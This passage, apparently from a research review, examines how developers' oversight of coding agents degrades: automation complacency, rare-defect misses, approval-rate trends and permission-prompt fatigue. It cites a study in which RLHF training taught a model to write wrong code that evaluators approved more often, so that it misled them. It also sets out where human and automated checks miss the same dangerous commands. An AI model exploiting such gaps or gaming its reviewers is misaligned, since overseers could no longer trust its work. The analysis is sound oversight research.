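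These studies suggest that a developer who uses a different model to review the agent's code shouldn't count on the two models making independent errors. However, none of the studies involved code review, and an agent can find mistakes by running a program, which a model answering a multiple-choice question can't do.

They also compare models with other models, whereas an audit depends on how much a model's errors overlap with a person's. Goel and colleagues mention earlier work on image recognition in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like those of humans. For code, the nearest evidence comes from comparing separate studies. Access control flaws are common in applications written largely by AI, and reviewers of Chromium OS usually missed flaws of this kind. In the study by Jost and colleagues, developers rarely protected against cross-site request forgery, with or without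 an assistant.

These findings suggest a positive covariance for some security flaws, at least among developers without special training in them. They come from different projects and people, so we cannot use them to calculate its size. They also do not show that it grows over time. It might grow if a developer learns how a system works mainly from the agent's code and explanations, and so picks up the agent's mistaken assumptions. To test this, researchers would have to measure how often the same developers miss the agent's typical errors at the start of a project and again months later.

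### What corrections leave behind

Over time, errors that the developer and the agent both overlook can also make up more of the agent's remaining errors, even if the developer develops no new blind spots. When a developer notices an error and corrects the agent, perhaps by adding a rule to the instruction file, the agent may make fewer errors of that kind, but errors the developer misses lead to no such correction.

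Suppose the agent makes 50 plain errors and 50 obscure errors per 1,000 changes, and the developer catches 80% of the plain errors and 20% of the obscure ones. After some months of corrections, the agent makes only 5 plain errors and 40 obscure ones per 1,000 changes. The developer still catches the same percentage of each kind.

| Per 1,000 changes | Plain errors (caught) | Obscure errors (caught) | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
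|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 (40) | 50 (10) | 50% | 50 |
| After corrections | 5 (4) | 40 (8) | 27% | 33 |

The catch rate has almost halved, yet a third fewer errors get through. The project is safer even if obscure errors do much more damage than plain ones, because fewer of both kinds get through. If the agent still made 100 errors and the catch rate had fallen to 27% because the developer had become a worse reviewer, 73 would get through. A falling catch rate alone therefore doesn't prove greater harm. To interpret it, we also need to know how many errors the agent makes, and what kinds.

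The improvement depends on the agent learning something general from each correction. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes a case in which corrections do not improve the final result. Engineers run two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate only the inputs on which the versions disagree. If the versions always give the same wrong answer when both fail, the engineers never find the shared errors and fix only those that one version makes alone. Each version improves, but a system that fails only when both versions fail is no more reliable than before.

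The equivalent in an audit would be an agent that stopped making exactly the errors the developer would have caught. In the example, 50 of the original 100 errors would disappear, and the developer would miss the other 50. The catch rate would fall to zero, but the number of escaped errors would stay the same. The developer would have less work to send back, and the software would be as safe as before.

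Ordinary debugging has a similar effect. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so the ones that remain are rarer and harder to find. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. But a developer reviewing an agent's code corrects the errors that are easy to notice, however often they would cause a failure, so the errors that remain need not be rare or harmless. For example, a missing ownership check may go unnoticed for years, until a customer changes an invoice number in the address bar and sees someone else's invoice.

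Ghimire and Damian found that real agents complied better after rule updates. This supports the first half of the correction process, in which the errors a developer notices become less common. We can't tell from it whether obscure errors also become less common, stay level or increase.

If the plain errors fell to 5 as before but the obscure ones rose from 50 to more than about 61, the reviewer would miss more errors than at the start. This could happen if the agent learned to avoid whatever its reviewer objects to without writing more correct code.

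### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows experimentally that training can have this effect. The researchers measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this common training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favours answers with high predicted ratings.

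For the programming part, they trained a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, on difficult algorithm problems. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they first watched their evaluators work and found that they usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program. The researchers then rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests supplied with the problem. This reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts matched each other.

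Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after the model's training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although those programs were barely more likely to be correct. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

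Wen and colleagues also looked at only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. On these, the share of wrong programs that the evaluators approved rose by 18.3 percentage points. The problems were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the rise. The programs written after training contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, and more often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote while still failing others. They were also less readable, so improved readability can't explain the rise either.

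The evaluators also made more mistakes on reading questions. They had three minutes to choose between two answers about a long passage, using the model's answer and its argument. When the reward came from a model trained on human judgements of such arguments, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

Training left the programming model's error rate about the same but raised the evaluators' miss rate. The evaluators had the same skill and time as before, but the model now made errors that their usual tests did not cover. The experiment used a single small model for each task, and evaluators with more time might have caught many of these errors, so its figures do not estimate how often people miss the errors of current agents.

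In daily work, the closest parallel to this experiment is an agent's memory of past sessions, where it records what the developer accepted and rejected. The parallel is inexact because the developer's approvals do not retrain the agent's model. If the agent treats acceptance as proof that a solution was right, it may reuse a function such as `get_invoice` because nobody objected to it the first time. If a correction states the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, the agent can apply it even where the developer would not have noticed the mistake.

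## Why attention falls when an agent is usually right

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a developer gives every change the same attention. But someone who has accepted two hundred sound changes in a row may skim the next one. This is automation complacency, which psychologists have studied mainly in pilots and plant operators watching instruments. Their evidence applies only partly to code.

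### Watching a machine that works

Companies automate a process because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) calls this an impossible task, because the computer works faster than the operator and considers more factors. The operator can't verify each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

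Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Bainbridge also argued that operators would monitor a system poorly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. A common countermeasure was to make them write down instrument readings, but people can copy a number without noticing what it is.

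Bainbridge argued from other people's research and ran no experiment. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). The same group's earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment of this kind in detail.

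In that experiment, 24 adults did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady at a set point. The third job was to watch four gauges and correct any pointer that drifted out of position, and the computer did most of it. When the computer failed to correct a drifting pointer, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press the right key.

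Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in each block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. The researchers warned all participants that the computer was not completely reliable and told them to catch whatever it missed.

Participants with the alternating computer were soon detecting more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant computer continued to detect few. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped catching faults. The constant-computer group then improved but still did not reach the other group's level. The two groups had been equally good at the task when they did it by hand.

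People whose computer always caught 14 faults were no worse at monitoring than people whose computer always caught 9. Whether the computer's reliability stayed constant seems to have mattered more than how high it was, although 24 people in four subgroups are too few to rule out a difference between the 14-fault and 9-fault groups. A coding agent does well on some kinds of task and badly on others, so a developer who notices this may stay more alert than one who thinks of the agent as "good" overall.

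The 1993 paper reports two experiments with 40 people in all. The gap in failure detection between constant and alternating reliability emerged after about 20 minutes. Participants' attention fell only when they had other work to do, and they detected failures very efficiently under either pattern when watching the gauges was their only task. A developer reading one pull request is in a better position to catch mistakes than one supervising three agents while answering messages.

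Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention, that both experts and novices show it, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Developers who spend months approving an agent's changes are getting this simple kind of practice, because they seldom learn what they missed.

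### Following a wrong recommendation

Complacency differs from automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation or fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Suppose the agent writes "only authorised customers can open an invoice" in the description of its pull request for `get_invoice`. A complacent developer approves the pull request without opening the diff because the last fifty were fine, whereas a developer showing automation bias reads the diff, wonders where the ownership check is, and drops the question because the description seems to settle it.

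Automation complacency and automation bias often occur together, and Parasuraman and Manzey regard them as overlapping, with attention central to both. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. If that holds for code review, telling developers to be sceptical of an agent's descriptions will achieve little.

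Automation bias can also spread from one step of a review to the next. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI tool that links a small change in a page's appearance to an unrelated issue. If the developer who opened the pull request accepts the link because it looks authoritative, later tools summarise the change in the wrong context and may assign reviewers with the wrong expertise. The example is hypothetical, and the paper also cites research in which developers eventually kept only 52% of an AI's suggestions. Many developers evidently change their minds after first accepting a suggestion.

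### When defects become rare

As an agent improves, its reviewer sees fewer defects. In visual search tasks, people look for a target, such as a weapon in a picture of a suitcase. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and many researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers.

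Stephen Mitroff analysed a much larger set of searches, from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Of the 78 items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The table compares the miss rates in the game (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*) with those for the mammograms (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*) and the range for laboratory studies (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

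| Search | Missed when rare | Missed when more common |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks | 30–40% or more | About 10% |
| Mammograms | 30% | 12% |
| Illegal items in a game | 73% (under 0.15% of the time) | 8% (over 1% of the time) |

Rarity may not explain all of these differences. Radiologists in a special session know that someone is studying them, and the rarest items in a game may also be harder to recognise. But players in the game missed items that seldom appeared even though they regularly found other illegal items. Likewise, a developer who corrects the agent's naming and error handling every day may still be bad at spotting a missing ownership check if one turns up twice a year.

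Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials with one where they appeared in about half. When targets were rarer, the criterion c rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift towards answering that no target was present. Sensitivity, d′, did not change reliably. In the terms of the first section, rarity makes reviewers more willing to approve without making them less able to tell good from bad.

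The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a typical sign that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Developers rarely receive such feedback, which suggests the effect is weaker in code review. But passing tests and weeks without problems in production may feel like proof that a mistaken approval was right.

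Professionals did not differ significantly from novices in the combined analysis, but results vary a good deal across individual studies of professionals. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells adjusted their criterion to the frequency of targets only when they received feedback. *Hip fracture or not?* found that when fractures were rare, experts reading X-rays became more willing to say "no fracture", whereas doctors from other specialties became more willing to report one.

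Expectation alone can change how long professionals look. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* draws on two studies in which 22 experienced radiologists each read 30 chest X-rays. Half the X-rays were always abnormal, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on normal images when they expected the fewest abnormalities and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most. Looking longer may not have made them more accurate. According to a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found that readers looked longer but were no more or less accurate.

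Some misses in the laboratory come from haste. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people who seldom saw a target got into a habit of quickly answering "no". They often realised their mistake a moment too late, and fixed it when the experiment let them correct their last answer. A developer can usually withdraw a hasty approval of a pull request, but may not be able to undo the deletion of a folder after allowing the agent to delete it.

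### When it makes sense to check less

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", and that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

The argument starts from the fact that attention is limited. Time a pilot spends checking one gauge is time away from something else, so each gauge has a best rate of checking, which depends on how often it goes wrong and how much harm a fault does. Even a pilot who checks at that rate will miss some faults while looking elsewhere, so a count of missed faults can't prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers have to establish that the pilot checked less often than the best rate.

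The flight simulator experiment is open to this objection. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges. Participants who then rarely looked at the gauges were arguably following instructions.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best strategy for when and where to look in this kind of task and compares it with earlier data to try to settle the matter. The best strategy was the same however reliable the computer was. People whose computer had constant, high reliability strayed further from that strategy, which fits complacency, but they came closer to it over time. If growing trust had been making them careless, they should have drifted further away. The result suggests they started with a poor strategy and gradually learned a better one.

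For a developer, the rational argument comes down to a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that a change contains a defect, H the developer's catch rate, L the loss if the defect gets through, and K the cost of checking. Checking pays when

p × H × L > K

Suppose a check costs $40 of the developer's time and catches 40% of defects. If a defect in a page's layout would cost $5,000, checking is worth the money only when p, the probability that a change is defective, exceeds 40 / (0.4 × 5,000), or 2%. If a leak of every customer's invoices would cost $500,000, the threshold is 0.02%, or one defective change in 5,000. When the agent's defect rate falls from 5% to 1%, the developer therefore has good reason to stop checking layouts, but not access to invoices.

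The developer also has to decide how closely to check. Suppose a $10 skim would catch 20% of defects, and another $30 of careful reading would catch a further 20%. For the $5,000 defect, the skim pays when p exceeds 1%, but the careful reading pays only when p exceeds 3%. If 2% of an agent's changes contain errors, it makes sense for the developer to skim every diff and read none of them carefully.

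Checking a machine's work very thoroughly can cancel the benefit of using it. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made all the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

The same logic may explain part of the low-prevalence effect. When a change looks suspicious enough to sit at position c on the scale from the first section, that suspicion multiplies the odds of a defect by e^(d′c). If W is the cost of wrongly stopping a sound change, the reviewer should stop a change once the odds of a defect, multiplied by L, exceed W. The best threshold is therefore

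c = ln[(1 − p)W / (pL)] / d′

The reviewer from the first section had a d′ of 1.68. If half of all changes are defective and a missed defect is as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 0 and the reviewer catches 80% of defects. If only 2% are defective, the best c is 2.32, and the reviewer makes the fewest wrong decisions by catching only 7% of defects. But if a missed defect is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c at that same 2% rate returns to 0 and the reviewer again catches 80%.

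Given these calculations, a low catch rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Carelessness would do harm if a developer checked everything the agent does with the same care, based on how it usually performs. The loss from a defect varies far more between changes than the time needed to check them, so the developer would check some changes too much and others far too little.

### What a clean record is worth

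A developer who checks the agent's work only when the likely benefit is worth the effort needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes. The obvious evidence is the agent's record, but any errors the developer missed appear in it as successes.

If 5% of changes are defective and the developer catches 40% of defects, the developer notices an error in 2% of changes. The chance of going through 50 changes without noticing any is

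(1 − 0.05 × 0.4)^50 = 0.98^50 = 0.36

So more than a third of the time, an agent that gets one change in twenty wrong will have a record of 50 changes that all look clean. Even then, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them contains a defect.

The record may still help the developer distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. The table shows the probability that the developer notices no errors in 50 changes if 5% of the agent's changes are defective, and if 1% are. The last column gives the ratio of these two probabilities, which is how strongly the record should count in favour of the better agent.

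| Developer's catch rate | Clean record if 5% are defective | Clean record if 1% are defective | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 61% | 7.9 |
| 40% | 36% | 82% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 78% | 95% | 1.2 |

A run of 50 changes in which the developer finds no defects is good evidence that the agent is the better one if the developer catches every defect, but almost no evidence if the developer catches only 10% of them. This makes it hard for developers to notice that their own checking has declined. A developer who relaxes after a good run finds fewer errors, so the run continues, and each further change with no defects found seems to justify relaxing.

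A rational developer can still judge whether the present level of checking is worth its cost without knowing p and H separately. Their product is the share of changes in which the developer finds an error, which is easy to count. In the example, a developer who finds an error in 2% of changes and saves $5,000 each time saves $100 per change on average, more than the $40 that the check costs.

The count works for errors that are fairly cheap and frequent, but not for rare, expensive ones. If an error would cost $500,000, a $40 check pays for itself by catching one such error in 12,500 changes, and few developers will review that many in years of work with one agent. Developers therefore can't learn from experience whether checking access to invoices is worthwhile, and have to reason about what could go wrong. The count also doesn't show what a closer check would have found.

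### From gauges to code

Reading code differs from watching gauges in ways that could make attention better or worse. The half-hour limit on vigilance applies to watching a display for a long time when almost nothing happens, whereas a developer chooses when to open a pull request and has plenty to read in it. A developer who loses concentration can also reread the same line, but the fault in the simulator was gone after ten seconds.

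But anyone who looks at a drifted pointer can see that it has drifted, while a developer can stare at `get_invoice` for ten minutes without seeing that it lets customers read each other's invoices. People who search suitcases for weapons also know roughly what a weapon looks like, whereas a silent defect may have no typical appearance. A developer can miss a defect because they weren't paying attention, didn't know the ownership rule, or never received the information they needed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who has a compact diff and passing tests but may never have seen the agent's riskiest decisions. Such a reviewer can look careless when the fault lies with an interface that didn't show them those decisions.

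Watching an agent while it works is much more like the simulator task. Commands scroll past while the developer does something else, and a dangerous one may finish before the developer looks up. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people supervised a computer that had taken over one of the three jobs, and later reported anything odd it had done. They reported 50% of the oddities when it was steering, 40% when it was monitoring the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel, the most complicated job. Only six people supervised each job, and they reported from memory. Still, the result gives no reason to expect people to supervise complicated work better than simple work.

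Some recent papers treat inattentive review of agents' code as an established fact. *The End of Code Review* (2026) asserts that reviewers approve this code without real scrutiny because it looks right, the tests pass and scrutiny takes too much effort. It then argues that other agents should do most of the reviewing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses practitioners' comments to build a theory in which a high volume of AI-written code leads to shallower reviews. The comments are good evidence that developers worry about inattention, but they don't measure how many defects reviewers miss.

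Few studies directly test whether reviewers pay less attention when an agent is usually right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) finds limited empirical evidence on how reviewers turn concerns about oversight into decisions on AI-written pull requests. In the closest experiment, cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. These reviews redirected the developers' attention. The number of minor problems they found rose, but the number of serious ones did not. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. The experiment doesn't show that they looked less carefully because the AI was usually right.

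To test complacency itself, researchers would have to vary how often an agent errs and measure how well developers catch the same defects. A test as sensitive as the one proposed earlier for familiar style would need about 385 judgements of defective code in each condition. If only 2% of changes in one condition were defective, developers would have to review about 19,000 changes in that condition, which would take more than 1,900 hours at six minutes each. Experimenters therefore plant defects far more often, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, so their participants can't get used to an agent that is nearly always right.

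## How review and approval change with months of use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or about 500 hours in six months. An hour-long experiment cannot show how a developer treats an agent after that much practice, so the evidence comes mostly from records kept by agent makers and code-hosting sites. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but they show what people approved and seldom whether the approval was a mistake.

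### Approvals of agents' pull requests

*Habituation at the Gate* (Haoran Yu and colleagues, June 2026) examined pull requests that coding agents submitted to public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. Nearly 2,500 people reviewed them, and the study focused on the 400 who had each reviewed at least ten, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The researchers split each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal parts, then pooled everyone's first tenth, everyone's second tenth and so on.

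| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

GitHub lets reviewers leave comments without approving or requesting changes, so a low approval rate does not mean that they rejected most of the code. More than half of the rise in approvals came from a fall in these comment-only reviews. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%.

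The change was modest for most people. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, a shift far too consistent to be chance. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

Most of the reviewers also had much less experience with agents than the developer in the billing example. The median reviewer wrote 17 reviews, so their "first tenth" was one or two pull requests, and only 52 of the 400 wrote 50 or more. The study does not separate reviewers who had set the agent's task themselves from those checking work that a colleague had requested.

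The researchers collected reviews of human pull requests from the same projects to check whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, which would have raised approval rates for both humans and agents. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, the human rate had dropped to 29.1% and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher.

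The comparison is limited because it covers groups rather than individuals. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of pull request, only 26 had reviewed enough of the agents' work in both periods for their early and late reviews to be compared. The kinds of work may also have shifted. If teams gave more of their routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones, approvals would rise for agents and fall for people even if no reviewer changed their standards. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed level, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but size doesn't reliably indicate difficulty.

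Among reviewers who dealt with more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. If reviewers approved more because they had grown used to one agent's style, we would expect the largest rise for the agent they knew best. The similar rises fit better with a change in attitude towards agents in general, or with all three agents improving. But the figures come from only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, so they aren't conclusive.

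### Why approvals might rise

The paper considers three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good and sensibly raised fewer objections. They may have approved code to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have started approving out of habit.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left on average 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed commented about as much as before. They argue that someone who had only become more trusting would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

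The number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone inspected the code, though, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. Approving a pull request also takes fewer comments than leaving it undecided with questions, so reviewers who shift towards approving will comment less. Better code, justified trust and habituation would all lead to fewer comments.

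Review times are no more informative, because the records don't include how long anyone spent reading. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but presumably nobody was looking at the pull request for most of that time.

The study's main gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it did not measure code quality. To see how much this matters, suppose that half of an agent's pull requests are defective and that the reviewer starts with the month-one rates from the first section, approving 50 of 100 changes. The table shows three ways approvals could rise to 65, about the same increase as in the study.

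| Situation | Defective changes (of 100) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approved | Defects approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 80% | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| The agent improves | 25 | 80% | 20% | 65 | 5 |
| The reviewer is readier to approve | 50 | 62% | 8% | 65 | 19 |
| The reviewer is less able to spot defects | 50 | 50% | 20% | 65 | 25 |

The same rise in approvals could therefore accompany half as many escaped defects or two and a half times as many. The agents probably did improve, since the makers of the four main ones all updated them during 2025.

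The researchers tried to rule this out by testing whether approval rose with the date, as it should if better agents were the cause, or with the reviewer's experience. They fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, with the date and the number of earlier reviews as predictors. Approval rose with experience for 65% of the reviewers, but with the date for only 46%. However, both predictors increase with every review a person does, so a model is unlikely to separate their effects using the 17 data points a typical reviewer supplies.

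An agent's code can also improve as its reviewers gain experience, even if the model stays the same. A team that corrects its agent adds rules to the instruction file, and its developers learn which tasks to give the agent and how to describe them. Approvals would then rise with experience, and only for agents' code, as the study found. Teams that received poor code may also have stopped using agents before anyone had reviewed ten pull requests, which would leave the more satisfied teams in the sample.

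*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up published in September, analysed the content of 10,104 inline comments by the same 400 reviewers. Two of its four measures captured how varied the wording was. The third counted references to specific code, such as file and function names, and the fourth recorded whether a comment asked a question, included code or told the author what to do. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but none of the four measures declined reliably, and comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

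This is some evidence against a general loss of care. But reviewers comment only on problems they notice, and one who had stopped thinking about access rules could still write detailed comments about naming. The wording of comments would also make a poor early warning, because where Yu and colleagues found any connection over time, approval mostly changed before the comments became more or less specific.

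They also used a language model to compare the meaning of each person's early and late comments. The two sets differed more than they would have if the comments had been in random order. This may be because people read less closely over time, or because the project moved on to other features. A program that used these differences to tell late comments from early ones did only slightly better than one that always guessed "late", on the measure the researchers chose.

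The follow-up is not an independent replication, because it has the same lead author and uses the same reviews as the first paper. It was therefore bound to find the same rise in approvals. The two papers differ on approval of human pull requests, which the first describes as falling and the follow-up describes as having no clear direction.

Researchers could fill the gap in both papers by tracing defects discovered later back to the reviews that missed them, as Paul and colleagues did for Chromium OS. They would need to compare the same person's early and late reviews and allow each change the same amount of time for defects to surface. Otherwise, recent approvals would look safer than old ones merely because fewer of their defects had been found.

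### Approvals of commands

A developer may review a few pull requests a day but answer dozens of permission prompts, so they have more opportunity to become habituated to the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. The increase does not show that individual users became less careful, since the users, the model and the mix of commands may all have changed.

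We should also expect a high approval rate if nearly all the commands are safe. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate for commands with the response to plans, which the agent presents before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, and Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more.

Plans also give users more to object to than commands do. A user can turn down a plan because they prefer another design or have changed their mind, but they have little reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder. The difference in how often users refuse the two does show that they are willing to refuse the agent when they have a reason.

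To find out what people do when a command really is dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

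Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Early in a session, they stopped about 17%, and after 50 or more prompts about 5%.

The drop could mean that testers became readier to approve anything, or that they became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. To know which, we need the share of harmless commands they refused, and Anthropic does not report it for the study. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If we assume that the testers started at that rate, the two possibilities look like this:

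| Stage of the session | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 |
| After 50 prompts, if readier to approve | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| After 50 prompts, if less able to tell | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |

The formulas for d′ assume that people judge every command, but many testers probably didn't read the prompt at all, which would explain the figures more simply. If everyone who read a clearly dangerous command stopped it, testers read about one prompt in six at the start and one in twenty later. Knowing more about dangerous commands would not have helped them with the prompts they didn't read.

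Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands, and it stopped 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped 137 (15%) of those 937, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that the check missed. This is some rare direct evidence that people and a machine tend to miss the same commands, which is the positive covariance described in the section on shared errors. Some commands were probably less obviously dangerous than others, and so harder for both to catch.

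These results are limited evidence about working developers. The testers were not in their own codebases and had no files of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read the prompts. They may also have assumed that a test environment was safe. But a developer who has seen months of harmless prompts in a familiar project has more reason than the testers did to expect the next one to be harmless.

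Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default for most of its subscribers, and it published the study to support that change. A low figure for human reviewers helped its case. The research company recorded the approvals, and the result is too lopsided for small choices in the analysis to reverse it. But another company might have designed a fairer test of people, for example by using testers who knew the project.

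The fall from 17% to 5% needs more caution than the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in each session, or how many testers saw it late. If the timing was not random, the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been those who clicked through quickly. The decline also happened within one session. Nobody has reported whether people return to 17% the next morning or start lower, which determines whether the effect builds up over months.

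Many regular users see few permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that allowed some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Over months of use, these users' auditing has changed more because of their settings than because their attention has faded.

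### Care with code and care with actions

A developer who has grown careless with prompts might still read the finished code closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and their data let us compare the two habits in the same people. The respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months.

Of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could be due to chance, so whether someone read code carefully barely predicted how they handled commands.

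Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without checking them, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that careful people both inspect diffs and check these actions, and a one-time survey can't separate the two explanations.

The survey did not follow anyone over time, but it asked how much independence respondents gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Developers who gave more independence did not make up for it with closer checks of actions or stronger safeguards. In 48 of 77 pairings of a kind of work with a type of action, those who gave more independence approved actions without close review more often. None of the 110 comparisons between independence and safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access, showed a reliable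 link. If developers give an agent more independence as they get used to it, these answers don't suggest that they tighten the remaining checks.

As an earlier section reported, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were less careful than those who didn't. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that heavy use doesn't fully explain it. Another difference between the groups, such as the kind of projects they work on, could still explain it.

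All of these figures are people's own accounts of the past month, and respondents may underestimate how often they click "approve".

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users may be moving their attention elsewhere rather than withdrawing it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by number of sessions. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

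Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users (a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the decline in step-by-step approval does not mean that supervision has worsened.

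This interpretation is reasonable and fits the argument that attention should go where it does the most good. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers reported that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Someone watching can also catch a misunderstanding that no single command would reveal. For example, if an agent asked for an invoice function starts rewriting the payment system, each file edit may look harmless in its own approval prompt.

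But the rise in interruptions may not mean more supervision in total. A user who answers prompts can redirect the agent by refusing one, and a user who has switched prompts off can only interrupt. Suppose a turn contains five prompts, and the user refuses 3% of prompts and interrupts 5% of turns. If these events are independent, the user steps in at least once in

1 − 0.97^5 × 0.95 = 18% of turns

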